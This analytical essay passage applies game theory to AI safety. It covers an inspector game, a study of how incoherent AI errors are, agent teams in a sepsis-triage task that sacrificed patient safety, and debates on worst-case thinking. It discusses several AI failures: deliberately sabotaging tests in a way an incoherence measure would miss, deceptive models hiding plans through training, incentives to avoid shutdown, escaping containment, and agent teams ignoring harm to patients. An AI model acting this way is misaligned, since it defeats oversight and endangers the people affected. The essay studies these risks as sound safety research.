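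Preparing for the wrong kind of attacker can make a network less accurate. The best robust CIFAR-10 network described earlier misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images, about ten times the error rate of an ordinary network. If an ordinary network misclassifies every altered image, the robust one makes fewer errors overall only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. An attacker who can choose the image doesn't need to alter it, since finding an unaltered image that the robust network gets wrong takes only 16 tries on average.

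This is a strong argument against particular games, but not against modelling attackers. Gilmer and colleagues exempt earlier work on spam and malware, where the attackers are real, and they ask for more realistic rules. Their criticism is weaker against the language-model games, because real people write jailbreaks.

### One inspector and two sites

Suppose one inspector guards two sites, and each failure happens at one site or the other. An attacker who knows the inspector's probabilities strikes the site the inspector is less likely to be watching. The equilibrium policy is to watch each site half the time, which catches half of all attacks. Accidents, however, happen at site 1 nine times out of ten.

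| Time spent at site 1 | Accidents caught | Informed attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0% |
| 75% | 70% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

If all failures are accidents, an inspector who follows the equilibrium policy catches 50% of them instead of 90%. Defenders of worst-case methods reply that the even split still catches half of all failures, whatever causes them. A worst-case bound covers every case in the ambiguity set, including cases that no adversary chose. For the same reason, a classifier that resists every change within the box also resists random noise within it.

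The reply is correct, but it depends on the set containing the accidents that actually happen. If one happens at a third site that nobody listed, neither policy catches it.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI failures look like the pursuit of a wrong goal by giving models the same task many times. They split the errors into bias, the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance, the part that changes. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

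$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i\right)}.$$

For coding tasks, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed. Suppose a task has two tests. A model that always passes the first and always fails the second has an average squared error of ½, all of it bias. A model that passes each test half the time has the same total error, but half of it is variance, so its incoherence is 0.5.

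The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 samples each. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, so they also compared answers to the same question. On the science questions and software repairs, longer attempts were substantially more incoherent than shorter ones but about as accurate.

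Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained transformers of different sizes to imitate an optimiser that minimises a simple mathematical function step by step. Bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

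Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their measure doesn't separate strategic errors from other errors. If a model passes a single test with probability *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, is *p*. A model that lacks the ability to pass the test fails every time and scores 0, which counts as perfectly coherent. A model that deliberately sabotages one attempt in ten, at random, and passes the rest scores 0.9. Good players of matching pennies would also look incoherent, because they have to randomise.

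The tasks also had clear right answers, so the study could provide little evidence about wrong objectives. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias from a badly specified objective would dominate as models become more capable, and conclude that research on this problem matters more. The frontier models they tested date from 2025, and systems available in late 2026 are much stronger.

### Teams in which nobody checks

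A group can fail even when each member does its job sensibly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient.

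The two goals were incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating a patient cost $4,000, while sending one home cost $500. Treating 27 patients brings the average cost across all 100 to $1,445 per patient, even if all 27 have sepsis. The study measured which compromise the agents chose, using the single agent's choice as the standard.

Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. But on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's results on one task therefore don't reliably predict how a team of its copies will behave on another.

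A language model then read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and recorded whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they account for 84% of the gap. This is good evidence that teams failed because nobody took charge of the whole program, although the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random. In the recommender runs, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

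Srinivasan and colleagues call the problem diffusion of responsibility. One possible cause is free-riding, which is easy to model as a game. Suppose checking the complete program costs an agent 1, and an undetected failure costs every agent 10. An agent working alone always checks. When there are *n* agents, each would prefer that somebody else did it. If they all use the same policy, then at equilibrium each skips the check with a probability *q* for which

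$$10\,q^{\,n-1} = 1.$$

When the number of agents increases from two to eight, *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.72, and the probability that nobody checks rises from 1% to 7%.

Plain neglect seems a better explanation here. The agents worked towards a shared goal, and nothing in the experiment rewarded an agent for saving itself effort. They tended to stay within their assigned tasks even when they saw a harmful result. Staying within a task is often sensible, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work unasked can also cause harm.

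Safety improved most reliably when the manager wrote a safety specification and also named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This does not settle whether the agents were free-riding or neglectful, because the remedy would help neglectful agents, but a single designated checker is also an equilibrium of the free-riding game. Peer review did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety. A better test would vary the number of coders or the effort checking takes while keeping everything else the same. If the agents are free-riding, each should check less as either one rises.

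### When to assume the worst

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) argues that people assume the worst case for several different reasons and often confuse them. The clearest reason is that something is optimising against them. Suppose there are 100 ways to get past a safety test and the developers block 99. A capable system optimising to get past the test will look for the remaining way and use it.

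Gradient descent does not search for gaps like this. If one in 100 of the models that training might produce is both dangerous and able to pass the test, the risk is 1%. Shlegeris concludes that developers should ask how common such models are, not just whether any exist. The same distinction separates accidents from attacks in the inspector's problem.

Other reasons for worst-case thinking don't need an opponent:

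- Most of the possible outcomes may be bad, so that even a random choice among them is dangerous.
- A solution to the hardest case also works in easier ones. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, although usually nobody does.
- Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely may still do the most good by preparing for situations worse than they expect.
- Many unlikely faults can add up. If there are 100 independent faults, each with a 1% chance, at least one happens 63% of the time.

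A comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often far easier to analyse than a realistic one. That is a good reason for theorists to study it, but it doesn't make the worst case likely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of treating AI safety like computer security, also argues against relying on defences. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states that the people operating an advanced AI system should never come into conflict with it. Under this principle, developers should not build a system that looks for ways to escape and then trust containment to stop it, because the system may find a kind of escape that nobody imagined. They should still build containment, but only as a backup, just as engineers put a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor that they have designed not to melt down.

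This principle favours games with a shared payoff, such as the off-switch game, over games that treat the machine as an attacker. Arbital calls implementing the principle a major open problem, mainly because of the incentive to avoid shutdown described earlier.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope were much more optimistic in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). They argue that gradient descent would tend to remove a secret plan to kill people, because the plan uses part of the network that training could turn into something that directly improves performance. On this view, training works against hidden plans and is not a contest that the developers might lose. Byrnes discusses the passage in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

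Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, replies that a capable agent with almost any goal can see that it needs to score well in training, so gradient descent improves its ability to score well but creates no pressure to change the goal. This objection is serious because training responds only to performance, and an honest model and a deceptive one that give the same answers throughout training get the same score. Belrose and Pope's argument works only if keeping the plan reduces the network's performance, and how much it does so is an empirical question that these essays do not settle.

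Byrnes objects that the argument may not apply to systems that learn differently from today's language models. People, for example, can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, while their brains go on learning. For systems trained like current language models, Byrnes finds many of the optimistic arguments plausible, but also many pessimistic ones.

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* defends the worst-case view differently. It argues that if the developers' safety assumptions are false, a system more capable than they are may discover this, so they would prefer it to be a weaker learner. Capability and safety do conflict here, but that doesn't make training an opponent, because training gains nothing from the developers' loss.

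*Useful does not mean secure* takes a sensible middle position. Developers should try to prevent powerful adversarial optimisation from arising, and if they succeed they won't need to be secure against it. They still need some security thinking, because a plan to detect such optimisation early requires a very reliable detector. Worst-case analysis is also appropriate once outsiders can attack a finished system, whatever the system's own goals are.

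### Putting mistakes into the game

Game theorists have several ways to model players who make mistakes. The delegation games described earlier, for example, have separate measures of an agent's capability and alignment. Other methods change the definition of equilibrium.

Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand equilibrium, from 1975, requires each policy to remain a best reply when the other players have a tiny chance of taking any action by mistake. Suppose a person can disconnect an assistant's stop button, and this choice affects the person's payoff only if the assistant makes an error that the button could stop. An assistant that never errs and a person who disconnects the button are then in equilibrium. If there is any chance of such an error, keeping the button connected is strictly better, so this pair of policies is not a trembling-hand equilibrium.

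Trembles can also remove a safe equilibrium. In the off-switch game, any chance that the human wrongly blocks a good action breaks the tie described earlier, so a robot that is certain the action is good no longer waits for the human.

Selten's trembling-hand perfection is mainly useful for breaking ties of this kind, because it takes the chance of a mistake to zero. If maintaining the stop button lowers the payoff by 1 and an unstopped error lowers it by 100, the button is worth keeping when errors happen more than 1% of the time, but the concept does not give the error rate.

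Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, allows larger mistakes. Each player takes action *a* with probability

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; e^{\lambda\, u(a)},$$

where *u*(*a*) is the action's expected payoff given that the other players also make mistakes. This is the Boltzmann formula from assistance games, applied to every player at once, so play approaches a Nash equilibrium as λ grows.

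In the earlier example of a guard and two buildings, one worth 2 and the other 1, the guard protects the more valuable building 67% of the time at the Nash equilibrium, and the thief robs it 33% of the time. With λ = 1, the guard protects it 64% of the time, and the thief, who is now careless, robs it 52% of the time, more often than a perfect strategist would.

In this model, mistakes become rarer as their consequences get worse. This is a reasonable description of a person who takes more care when the stakes are high, but a poor one of bugs or unfamiliar inputs, because worse consequences do not make them less likely.

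Random faults need a simpler change. The modeller lets Nature cause accidents with fixed probabilities, while a real opponent still chooses its attacks. In the inspector's problem, suppose a share *s* of failures are attacks by someone who knows the inspector's policy. Always watching site 1 catches 0.9(1 − *s*) of all failures, and the even split catches half. Watching site 1 is therefore better only when attacks make up less than 4/9 (about 44%) of failures.

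The inspector still has to estimate *s*, which may depend on the policy. If site 2 is never guarded, attacks become more profitable and may become more common, while accidents continue at the same rate. Records from a period with few attacks can therefore be misleading.

Some random errors can be reduced without game theory. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several o4-mini answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. Averaging therefore reduces scattered mistakes but not errors that all the answers share. It is also often impractical for agents acting in the world, because they usually cannot undo their actions and try again.

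A model of random faults also covers only the faults someone has included. Adding a third site to the inspector's problem takes one more line of algebra, but someone first has to know that the site exists. In the sepsis experiment, finding the missing faults meant running the complete program on patient records and checking which patients it missed. Single agents did this more often than teams.
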